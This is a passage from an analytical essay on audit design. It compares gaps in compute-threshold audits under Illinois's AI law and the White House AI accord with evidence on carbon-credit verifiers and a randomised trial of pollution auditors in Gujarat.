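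The Act has no counting method, no error margin and no duty to document the estimate. It does not mention synthetic data, reward models or recomputation, all of which the EU guidelines address. A developer with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, of which 2 × 10^25 was recomputation, would be over the threshold if recomputation counts and under it if it does not, and both readings are plausible.

The audit does not explicitly cover the definitions, and it starts only after a company has accepted that it meets them. A developer whose lowest defensible compute count is just under 10^26 has no frontier model, so it needs no framework and no auditor, even though an auditor would be the person most likely to find an undercount.

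Other provisions do not fill this gap. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, giving names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The Act does not list a compute figure among the required contents, although the agency apparently has some freedom to require more information. The Act also protects employees who report violations, but only if they are responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps the training logs may not qualify, and would then have to rely on other whistleblower law.

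An auditor could still have to check compute in two situations. In the first, a company already has a frontier model and has trained a second model with what it estimates was 9 × 10^25 operations. The company's framework must apply to its frontier models, so an auditor confirming that it covers all of them has to know whether the second model is one. In the other situation, the framework itself refers to compute, for instance because the company promises extra tests whenever a new model uses several times the compute of the last one. The auditor would then need the compute count to judge whether the company kept its promise.

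In both situations the auditor would have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require the review to take place on its premises, which would slow recalculation but not prevent it. But the audit clause does not clearly forbid an auditor from taking the company's list of frontier models as given.

Illinois will also let a developer comply by following a designated federal rule. That rule would have to require independent audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reports, but this requirement does not mention compute.

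### The White House accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, including risks of cyberattacks and of biological and chemical harm. An internal team checks that these controls operate properly, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they are working. An independent committee of the board oversees all three.

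Whether controls are "working" is in principle a question about results. A control meant to stop a model from breaking into other systems works only if it stops the model, and an evaluator could test that by attacking the control. On a generous reading, this is a more demanding task than the Illinois auditor's. But the accord doesn't specify what evidence would show that controls are working, so an evaluator could instead read the company's procedures, interview some staff and conclude that the controls seem to be operating.

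The accord also does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator could agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for a judgement on the whole system. Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms, but the gaps are real.

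Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies agreed in December that each would form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due a month later, and each company aims to hold a meeting of its independent board committee by then, but no deadline applies to the auditor's work.

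The companies will therefore hire auditors before the minimum standards are due. Unlike a carbon verifier, an AI auditor who signs a contract in December may not yet know the criteria, and the company under audit will help write them. But starting early could let auditors point out vague or untestable standards before the companies settle on them.

The accord is voluntary, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the parties announced no enforcement mechanism. None of the four layers concerns the amount of training compute, so an auditor could complete the work as the accord describes it without opening a training log.

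### The case for auditing conformity

These texts are mainly meant to make developers manage risks, so it would be unfair to judge them as compute audits. The compute threshold is a simple way to decide which developers to cover. For a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, a 30% error in the count would not change which side of either threshold it falls on. An auditor's time is probably better spent checking whether the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and acts on the results.

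Conformity criteria are also easier to apply fairly. An Illinois auditor can check whether a company published its framework, reviewed it within the year and explained a change within 30 days, and a second auditor would very likely agree. The company also knows in advance what the auditor will look for. An auditor told to confirm that a framework adequately prevents catastrophes would have to give an opinion on a question about which experts disagree widely, with no reference measurement to settle it.

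The EU's compute rule lets providers use any method, so two companies with identical training runs could report figures that differ by tens of percent and both stay within the margin. A single prescribed method would make the figures comparable, but as with carbon credits, any error in the method would affect every provider's figure and every auditor would pass it. For a threshold, where each figure has to be right on its own, the EU's approach seems better, provided that someone tests the result.

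The Commission acknowledges that the market for external model evaluators is still developing and that their methods may at first be inconsistent. Desai notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Existing firms can start procedural audits now. Requiring them to certify outcomes immediately might produce few audits, or many confident opinions based on little evidence.

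These arguments are strong for safety frameworks, where nobody can measure the true answer, but weaker for the compute count, which has a true value now that the EU has defined, at least roughly, which operations to include. Checking the count need not take much work either, since it matters mainly for models close to a threshold. Those models are hard to find, however, because a developer that puts its model just below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, and in Illinois may not have an auditor at all.

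## What independent re-estimates of certified carbon credits found

Audits under the new AI laws have barely begun, so nobody can yet compare AI auditors' conclusions with the truth. Researchers can make that comparison for carbon credits, at least roughly, because satellites have recorded what happened to the forests. Based on the rules, we would expect verifiers to catch application errors and many input errors, but to pass method errors. Forest projects, which have the best evidence, mostly fit this pattern. Cookstove and rice projects seem to have failed in ways that a diligent verifier had a better chance of catching.

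### Who audited the known failures

Giles and Coglianese (2025) warned in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* that more than 80% of issued credits might not reflect real emission reductions, a figure they took from other people's research. Their own data, in a longer report behind the editorial, only identify which firms audited the worst cases.

They examined the audits of 95 Verra projects in three categories (forest protection, rice growing and cookstoves) that either Verra or peer-reviewed research had identified as seriously over-credited. According to their replies in REDD-Monitor, there were 305 audits, and 21 of Verra's 33 approved verifiers had taken part in at least one.

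Coglianese explains the reason for this design in the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy podcast *The Conflicted Role of Auditors in Carbon Markets*. If one or two careless firms had approved all the bad projects, Verra could fix the problem by dropping them. Nearly two-thirds of the firms were involved, so a few careless firms seem unlikely to explain the problem.

The sample does not show how common over-crediting is, because every project in it was a known failure. It also has no comparison group. A large firm that has audited hundreds of projects will probably have audited at least one bad one even if it is careful, so a fair ranking of verifiers would need each firm's failures as a share of all its audits. Developers chose and paid the verifier in every case, so the sample cannot isolate the effect of payment. Measuring it would take an experiment that changes who pays.

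Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects, study finds* (2025) first reported that two-thirds of the verifiers had "failed to identify the flaws", then corrected this to say that they had been involved in signing off on the projects. The correction matters because a verifier may have seen what was wrong with a baseline but had no grounds under the rules to refuse it.

Verra objected that Giles and Coglianese had sampled less than 4% of its 2,485 registered projects, had picked ones they already knew to be overstated, and had relied on other people's conclusions about them. The verifiers' association also complained of selective sampling. Giles and Coglianese replied, correctly, that they had explicitly said the sample was "not intended to be representative". The objection only refutes the claim that the sample was representative, which they did not make.

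Verra's other point is stronger. By its initial count, four verifiers carried out most of the validations in which problems were found. Both counts can be true, because the other one includes every firm that did any of the audits. There may have been a few bad firms as well as a wider problem.

A 2024 review in *Nature Communications*, led by Benedict Probst of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, covered 2,346 projects that had produced a fifth of all credits issued, nearly a billion tonnes. It estimated that more than 84% of those credits did not reflect real reductions. Probst told Mongabay that even with better audits, "you still often have flawed methodologies".

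### How researchers re-estimated forest credits

The most disputed re-estimate is by West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*. They studied 27 VCS forest projects in six countries. West and colleagues replaced each developer's forecast of deforestation with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other forest areas that had no project:

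1. They looked for areas with similar characteristics and similar clearing in the surrounding 10 kilometres.
2. They chose weights so that the mix had the same history of deforestation as the project site.
3. They checked whether the mix still tracked the site in the last years before the project started, and dropped sites where the match was poor. This left 26 of 31 sites, since some projects have several.
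4. They used the deforestation that satellites later observed in the mix as the new baseline.

Only six of the 26 sites showed some evidence of less deforestation than their controls. For the 18 projects with enough public data on their baselines, developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020. With the new baselines, about 5.5 million (6.2%) of these represented real reductions. West and colleagues blame exaggerated baselines more than failed conservation. They suggest that developers may have forecast badly, that baselines fixed for ten years missed later changes, or that some developers deliberately inflated them.

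### The case against the forest estimate

Verra considers the study discredited. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) give the most detailed rebuttal, with arguments specific enough to check, in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Several of these researchers work for Space Intelligence, a company whose chief scientist Verra cites in its defence, and one sits on a Verra advisory group.

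Mitchard and colleagues point to two calculation errors. West and colleagues compared their estimates with the number of credits developers had expected rather than the smaller number Verra had issued, and they used the wrong deforestation totals when converting hectares into tonnes. If Mitchard and colleagues are right, correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from the published 6.1% to 9.8%, so about nine in ten were still not real.

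Their objection to the satellite data could matter more. Suppose a map detects a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly marks a share *a* of standing forest as cleared. If these rates are the same in the project and its control, and the two areas are the same size, then:

measured difference in clearing = (*d* − *a*) × true difference in clearing

Most of the false alarms cancel out, but the missed clearing does not, so a successful project's benefit looks smaller than it was. For wet tropical forest, the map's makers report a detection rate of *d* = 0.83 and a false alarm rate of *a* = 0.002, which makes the measured difference about 17% too small. Correcting it would raise the 9.8% to roughly 12%. But a study of drier African countries found *d* = 0.19 and *a* = 0.08, and at those rates the map would miss 89% of a project's benefit.

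That second correction would overturn the result if it applied everywhere, but it probably doesn't. Mitchard and colleagues apply it to an African average of 16% effectiveness and conclude that the real figure could be well over 100%, which would mean the projects saved more forest than their own baselines predicted would be lost. It seems more likely that the error rates from dry woodland are too pessimistic for at least some of these sites.

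Mitchard and colleagues' strongest objection is to the choice of control areas. One project in the Democratic Republic of Congo protects dense rainforest inside a logging concession. Three of its four control areas were in savanna woodland, the fourth was more than 600 kilometres away, and none was in a logging concession. When Mitchard and colleagues removed one filter from the procedure, the result reversed for seven sites. The estimate for a Colombian project changed from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. They also applied stricter matching tests, which 24 of 30 sites failed.

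These are good reasons not to trust West and colleagues' figure for any single project. Whether they restore confidence in the credits as a whole depends on the results of other methods.

### What the other forest studies found

Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, combined six evaluations covering 44 projects. The evaluations used different control areas, statistical methods and satellite maps. Together, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the independent estimates supported, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 26.5. A few very large projects drove much of this, and the ratio falls to about 4.0 without the nine projects that issued the most credits. Three projects, two in Madagascar and one in Peru, claimed less than they achieved.

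West co-authored this study, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier one. But the team tested the satellite objection. In 36 project areas, a European Union map of tropical forest showed a median loss of 0.26% a year, compared with 0.17% in the projects' own certified data. The public map therefore did not miss clearing that the projects' maps had found. West and colleagues used a different public map in the earlier study, so this doesn't fully answer the objection to it, but studies using the European map also found heavy over-crediting.

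*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller excess in 23 projects, two of which accounted for about half of the area claimed. Tang and colleagues published another estimate in *Science* in 2025, and Asianet Newsable summarised it in *Study reveals most forest-based carbon credits lack real climate impact*.

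| Re-estimate | Projects | Comparison | Share of the claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues | 18 | 5.5 million of 89 million expected credits | 6% |
| Tang and colleagues | 52 | 35 million of 228 million issued credits | 15% |
| Swinfield and colleagues | 44 | Claims 10.7 times the independent estimate | 9% |
| Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues | 23 | 31,822 of 123,099 claimed hectares | 26% |

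The four estimates are not independent, because some of the same projects and data appear in more than one row. They also vary widely, from 6% to 26%. But even the highest estimate implies that the projects claimed almost four times what they achieved, whereas Verra's materiality limit is 1% or 5%.

Over-credited projects may still have reduced deforestation. In its technical review of the criticism, Verra points to an earlier study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues, which found that projects had cut deforestation by 47% in their first five years. A reduction of that size is compatible with heavy over-crediting. For example, if similar forests lose 0.4% a year and a project loses 0.2%, the project has halved its losses. If its approved baseline was 1%, however, it has claimed credit for avoiding 0.8 percentage points of loss when it avoided only 0.2.

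### How far a re-estimate counts as ground truth

Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. 2023* argues that West and colleagues simply assume that their synthetic baselines are right and the developers' are wrong. This is a fair complaint about any re-estimate, since the true baseline is unobservable. If R is the reported figure, T the truth and E the re-estimate, then:

R − T = (R − E) + (E − T)

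Researchers can calculate R − E but not E − T, the re-estimate's own error. They can still usefully study whether that error could plausibly be large enough to account for all of R − E.

Outside researchers may overlook local threats to a forest. If developers deliberately choose threatened forests and researchers can't see the threat, the control areas will be safer than the project areas, and the projects will look less effective than they were. Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues tested how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to change their results. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues had used the same approach when the statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a shared genetic trait might explain why smokers got more lung cancer. They showed that the trait would have to be nine times as common among smokers to explain the link.

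In five of the 23 projects, the independent estimate already matched or exceeded the claim. The strongest factor that Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues could observe was accessibility, or travel time to the nearest urban centre. A hidden factor as strong as accessibility would reconcile the estimate with the claim in five more projects. One twice as strong would bring the total to 15, and one three times as strong to 17. The researchers know of no proposed factor that strong. The test covers only hidden factors, not other possible errors in the statistical model.

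The re-estimates also deserve more trust than the original baselines because the researchers did not earn more if the number came out high. They used deforestation that happened during the project, so a fall in timber prices or a new conservation law should affect the controls as well. *The REDD controversy*, by the carbon ratings firm Calyx Global, notes that synthetic controls, like all baselines, work only if the past predicts the future. But a synthetic control needs only that two similar areas keep responding in similar ways, whereas a developer's forecast typically needs past rates of clearing to continue. Researchers have also tested some of these methods on simulated landscapes, where they knew the true rate of deforestation.

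So a re-estimate is a reasonable reference measurement for a methodology or a large group of projects, where random errors partly average out and the overstatement is several-fold, but it would be a poor way to enforce a 5% materiality limit on one project. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues (2025), who are themselves critics, say in *Demystifying the Romanticized Narratives About Carbon Credits From Voluntary Forest Conservation* that no single after-the-fact method is definitive.

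### Why a conformity audit would have missed most of the forest excess

Swinfield and colleagues also tried to trace the causes of the excess in 17 projects. They started from the independent estimate and swapped in the projects' own figures one at a time:

| Step | Avoided deforestation, % a year | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Independent estimate | 0.18 | |
| Use the projects' own data on clearing inside their boundaries | 0.20 | about 2% |
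| Use the projects' reference areas instead of matched controls | 0.64 | 57% |
| Adjust for the projects' maps detecting less clearing | 0.35 | about −38% |
| Use the projects' forecasts, which gives the certified figure | 0.95 | about 78% |

The share attributed to the forecasts is whatever the other steps leave unexplained, so it is very uncertain. With only 17 projects, most of the individual steps were not statistically significant. Still, the top of the table shows that clearing inside the project explains almost none of the excess, even though it is the main thing a verifier can check against outside evidence at verification.

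The excess came from the baseline. In one Peruvian project, the reference area, the nearby forest the developer used to forecast clearing, had a mean travel time of 13.8 hours and was 78% forested, while the project area had a mean travel time of 25.5 hours and was 95% forested. Across the 17 projects, reference areas were easier to reach and had less forest than project areas, and both traits tend to go with more clearing.

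Most of this looks like method error. Two of the four methodologies in use required the reference area's exposure to the causes of deforestation to be within 10% of the range in the project, another allowed 20%, and the last set no similarity requirement. Some reference areas may have broken even these limits, which would be application error that a diligent verifier should have caught. The comparison doesn't show whether any did, because it measures only how different the areas were.

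Developers could also choose the methodology and the approaches within it. Carbon Market Watch's *Error log* (2023) criticises Verra for this flexibility and says verifiers were free to treat the check as a "tick the box exercise". Swinfield and colleagues found that, for most projects, another approved methodology or different settings in the same one could have given a more credible figure.

Some developers tested how well their forecasting models reproduced past deforestation, on a scale from 0% to 100%. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues cite an examination of nine projects in which the best score was 11.7% and three scored below 1%. A verifier could have read these scores and had no rule that made them disqualifying.

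A determined verifier could still have invoked Verra's "accurate and conservative" principle, since anyone could see on a map that a reference area was closer to a road. But the verifier would have had to tell the paying client that a permitted choice was unacceptable. Giles told Mongabay that she had counted over 100 judgements by the verifier in a single audit, which also left plenty of room for leniency. After validation, the baseline could stay fixed for ten years, so later verifiers inherited it.

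Some forest projects failed for reasons other than flawed methods. Giles and Coglianese cite the Kariba project in Zimbabwe, which four verifiers approved and which received as many as 30 times the credits it deserved. Verra replies that Kariba involved a self-acknowledged bad actor and that the case raises legal and governance problems beyond verification. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues also describe a review of 18 forest projects, which found that verifiers often failed to detect non-compliance with social safeguards, or accepted the developer's excuse when they did detect it.

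### Cookstoves: data about households

A cookstove project distributes stoves that burn less wood. The number of credits it earns depends roughly on how many stoves people received, how many still use them, how much wood each one saves, and how much of that wood would not have grown back. The first two are facts about particular households, and the third depends on how they cook. If a developer reports that 90% of households use their stove but only 45% do, the project gets twice the credits it should, even if the formula is sound.

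The best-known failure is C-Quest Capital, whose projects are the cookstove cases in Giles and Coglianese's sample. According to Verra, the company disclosed in June 2024 that its former chief executive had allegedly committed fraud that led to over-crediting, and federal authorities brought criminal charges. In October 2024, Chris Lang of REDD-Monitor reported on Verra's cancellation of 5 million of the company's credits. The cancellation gives some idea of the scale of the over-crediting, but it is a registry's correction, not an independent estimate of the wood saved.

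If the allegations are true, this is mainly input error, which recalculation cannot find. Visits to households chosen by the verifier might have revealed it. Verra calls it unfair to blame verifiers for a developer's alleged crime. That is reasonable if the deception would have survived a proper evidence check, but detecting false evidence is one of the main reasons to send a verifier.

Verra also says that the stringent measurement techniques in its new cookstove methodology will prevent a repeat. If better measurement rules can prevent this, the old rules presumably required evidence that was too easy to invent. In that case, some of the responsibility lies with the old methodology rather than the verifiers.

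Drilled, a climate news outlet, describes project files that contain little evidence. An Indian project claimed to have distributed 700,000 to 800,000 LED bulbs but listed only about 20 interviews with users, and its location file showed a map of India. Another Indian project, for cookstoves, used agreements with users from the developer's previous project because it had not yet handed out its own stoves. Those agreements may be acceptable in a forecast, but they are not evidence that anyone uses the new stoves. Several projects identified users' locations only by state.

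The climate economist Danny Cullenward told Drilled that weak methodologies make verification "effectively window dressing". The methodologies for these projects may not have required addresses. If so, a conformity audit would not have flagged the missing addresses, and even a sceptical verifier would have had trouble finding the households.

### Chinese rice: projects that Verra later rejected

Flooded rice fields emit methane, and draining them for part of the season reduces these emissions. Rice projects earn credits for persuading farmers to drain their fields, so the reductions they claim depend on how farmers managed water before and during the project.

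Holder reports in *'Rigorous quality control'* that Verra rejected 37 such projects in China after verifiers had passed them, and imposed "significant sanctions" on the organisations involved. Verra suspended four verifiers over these projects. In its reply to Giles and Coglianese, it acknowledges "real concerns around the performance of certain VVBs" and presents the suspensions as proof that its oversight works.

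By Verra's own account, this was a failure of verification. A diligent conformity audit should have stopped these projects, since Verra's reviewers later rejected them under the programme's rules. Of the three project types, this is the clearest case where stricter conformity audits would have helped. But Verra did not say in its reply what the verifiers missed, so it is hard to tell application error from input error. The rejections establish that the projects should not have qualified, but they do not show how much methane the farmers avoided.

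The rejections also make the count of 95 projects harder to interpret. Verra found the rice failures by checking conformity, while researchers found many of the forest failures by estimating the projects' actual effects, and a project can fail either test and pass the other.

Similar problems have appeared elsewhere in China. REDD-Monitor's *Verra cancels four tree planting projects in China* reports that, after the cancellations, Verra required the verifiers of 35 more projects to ask the Chinese authorities whether the projects' official authorisations were valid. Those 35 projects had already issued 14.2 million credits. Confirming a document with the office that supposedly issued it is a basic test for input error, and it would have been cheaper before the credits were issued.

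### Nobody has divided the total among the three errors

None of these studies measures how much of the overstatement was application error, input error or method error. The forest studies measure only the total. Swinfield and colleagues come closest to separating the causes because they divide the excess by stage of the forest calculation, but a bad reference area could be a permitted choice or a breach of the rules. The cookstove and rice cases show that verifiers passed claims with bad data or poor conformity, but not how many tonnes of overstatement came from each.

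To divide the gap properly, someone would have to recalculate the claims, test the evidence and make an independent estimate for the same sample of projects. Outsiders can rarely recalculate a claim. West, Alford-Jones and colleagues say that a forest project's calculations are in most cases virtually impossible to replicate from its public documents. Verifiers may see more of the developer's data, so they are better placed to recalculate claims and test evidence, and they could pass the results to researchers who make the independent estimates.

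## Field experiments that scored auditors against a second measurement

The carbon evidence cannot show how much it matters that developers choose and pay their verifiers, because that takes an experiment in which some auditors work under different terms. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran such an experiment on audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, which gave them something close to ground truth.

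### The ordinary system

Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires a private audit firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and suggest improvements. The firm sends its report to the plant and to the state regulator, which can fine the plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

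The safeguards were good on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm that filed false reports could lose its certification.

But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. Plants in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample. Since plants paid less than that, many auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

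### What changed for half the plants

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues randomly put 233 of them under a new system for two years and left the other 240 in the ordinary one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
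3. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings. Their staff arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same technology. The colleges never audited this class of plant themselves.
4. In the second year only, the auditor's fee depended on accuracy.

The researchers scored accuracy by subtracting the back-check reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading, then dividing by the standard deviation of the back-check readings (a measure of how widely they vary). They averaged these differences for water and for air, then averaged the two results. An auditor who matched the back-checks exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000. Because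 the formula averages positive and negative differences, an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also back-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there did not expect the back-checks, and the regulator never saw the results.

### How far the auditors were from the back-checks

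The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the ordinary system reported that 93% of plants were within the limit and that 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. In the back-checks, 19% of plants were in that range and 59% were over the limit.

Unlike the audit readings, the back-checks did not bunch just under the limit. They would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet. Auditors booked their visits in advance, so a plant could have run its filters harder that day. That may account for some of the gap between the audits and the back-checks, but it does not explain why so many audit readings fell just under the limit or why audits sold for less than they cost. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the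 back-checkers did, probably because writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than sampling a clean plant properly.

| Second-year comparison | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check particulate readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
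| Average understatement by auditors, all pollutants | 0.30 standard deviations | 0.09 standard deviations |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported many more particulate readings just under the limit than the back-checkers did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that those under the new system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. Lack of skill can't have been the main problem, because firms that reported violations at one plant were hiding them at another. The same comparison using back-checks gave a smaller, less certain improvement in accuracy (0.15 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10), partly because far fewer readings had a matching back-check.

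### What the plants did about their pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at 408 plants across both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. A few very dirty plants in the ordinary system contributed to this difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of public policy, is therefore slightly generous in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* when it credits the reform with a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants".

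The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points. Nearly all the reduction in pollution came from the dirtiest plants, which suggests that accurate audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of violations where the reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

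About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants in the ordinary system. Back-checking auditors does not address these missing reports.

### What the trial can separate

The random assignment of plants shows that the package worked, at least in this setting and over two years, but not which part worked, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and change nothing if nobody checked the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would stay valuable even with back-checks.

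During the final round, auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked at an ordinary plant became more accurate at other ordinary plants. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative, but it suggests that the prospect of a second measurement can make auditors more accurate even when no penalty is attached.

The change in pay at the start of the second year gives a rough estimate of how much the accuracy bonus added. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had drifted down over the first year. When the bonus began, it jumped by 0.257 standard deviations relative to the ordinary system, with a standard error of 0.092. This is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison because the researchers also drew a new allocation of auditors for the second year and showed auditors how the formula scored their first-year readings. The jump also doesn't directly measure a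 gain in accuracy, since plants under the ordinary system had no back-checks in the first year to compare with.

This jump of 0.257 standard deviations can't simply be added to what the rest of the package had achieved. At the start of the trial, before any bonus, auditors in the new system already reported pollution 0.218 standard deviations higher than the others. The two figures add up to 0.475, which is more than the entire understatement of 0.30 in the ordinary system. The back-checks at the end of the second year, with the bonus in force, put the total gain in accuracy at only 0.21. More plausibly, accuracy slipped during the first year, perhaps as auditors noticed that a poor back-check had no consequences, and the bonus restored it. The estimates are imprecise, so the bonus could have done somewhat more or less than this, but most of the initial improvement came without it.

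The whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, and Duflo and colleagues very tentatively estimate its benefits at $7,300. They also warn that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

### Bias in matters of judgement

Many auditors in Gujarat probably knew they were making up readings. Carbon credit verifiers may have a subtler problem that Giles and Coglianese stress, self-serving bias, which leads them to favour the client unconsciously.

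Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study decision-making, gave 139 auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. They told half to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and the other half that a company doing business with it had. According to Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession*, the first group was 30% more likely to find that the accounts complied with accounting rules. Imagining a different client was enough to change the auditors' verdicts, even though nobody's income depended on the answer. Because the cases were ambiguous by design, the experiment can't show which group was closer to the truth.

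The same researchers had students play auditors in a simulated sale of a company. The students consistently favoured their clients even when offered a reward for accuracy, according to the finance magazine CFO. Accuracy pay probably did help in Gujarat, but the task there was different. Auditors in Gujarat knew they could earn the bonus by taking the sample and writing down the result, whereas someone valuing a company can sincerely try to be accurate and still lean towards the client.

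Paying verifiers for accuracy should work better for measurements than for judgements. A forest verifier's bonus would have to depend on agreement with an independent estimate of the baseline. Those estimates vary widely, so the bonus would partly reward guessing the estimator's method. Changing who hires the verifier avoids this problem, and the vignette experiment suggests it would make some difference to judgements too.

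### Later reforms that kept the random assignment

Italy provides evidence on random assignment alone. Italian mayors chose the auditors of their own municipal budgets until a 2011 reform replaced that choice with a lottery. Each municipality switched when its auditor's term expired, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not (Accounting Today, *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*). Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that municipalities with randomly assigned auditors significantly and persistently improved their budget surpluses and debt repayments. The effect was largest where the risk of a captured auditor had been highest.

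Vannutelli's study is weaker evidence about accuracy than the Gujarat trial, because nobody re-audited the budgets. The improvement in finances suggests that the auditors were stricter, but it does not show that their reports were true. The effect was larger with more expert auditors, which Vannutelli takes as a sign of a possible trade-off between independence and information. Duflo and colleagues raise a similar concern about financial audits, where learning a client's books takes time, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

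Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now allocates them, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL does not mention back-checks or accuracy pay in its account of the scheme.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) took a similar approach in its national Environment Audit Rules. The rules have required random assignment of auditors to projects since August 2025, but leave fees to later guidelines. They also allow the same auditors to verify activities that can generate tradeable credits under India's Green Credit Rules, so random assignment may reach a market much like the one for carbon credits. However, under one clause, an auditor's tasks include audits assigned by the project's owner, and it is unclear how these fit with random assignment.

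The Indian rules require no random back-checks and set no bonus for accuracy, though the ministry could add back-checks through guidelines. A designated agency must monitor auditors' performance. If an auditor's report conflicts with a government officer's, the officer's generally prevails, so a second measurement can overrule the first where one exists. The current rules mainly remove the auditor's reason to please the client. They do much less to reward careful measurement, and Gujarat's experience suggests that both matter. Xie and Faure (2025) warn in *The Regulation of Third-Party Verification Entities in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Schemes* that relying on private verifiers can also leave emissions trading schemes without accurate data.

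### Why a second reading works, and what it misses

Back-checks worked in Gujarat because the same chimney was still emitting the same pollutants ten days later, so someone could repeat the reading. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but over many plants an honest auditor's errors should roughly cancel out, while a habit of understating will show up in the average. The sample can also be small. If colleges re-measure 20% of reports at random, an auditor who invents ten reports has only about an 11% chance (0.8^10) of having none of them re-measured.

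The back-checkers used the same procedure as the auditors, so in the earlier notation their reading B is an estimate of f(x), the method applied to true inputs, rather than of the truth T. Apart from day-to-day variation,

R − B ≈ [R − f(x′)] + [f(x′) − f(x)]

Comparing the auditor's result with the back-checker's captures application error and input error, but not method error. If the sampling procedure gives results that are 20% too low, both results will be 20% too low, so they will agree.

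Back-checks cannot reveal a badly chosen standard either. Gujarat's limits apply to concentrations, such as 30 milligrams per litre for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic pollution in water. A plant could halve its concentration by using twice as much water while discharging the same amount of pollution, and a back-check would confirm that it complied. To conclude that water pollution had fallen, Duflo and colleagues also needed their finding that the volume of wastewater had not changed.

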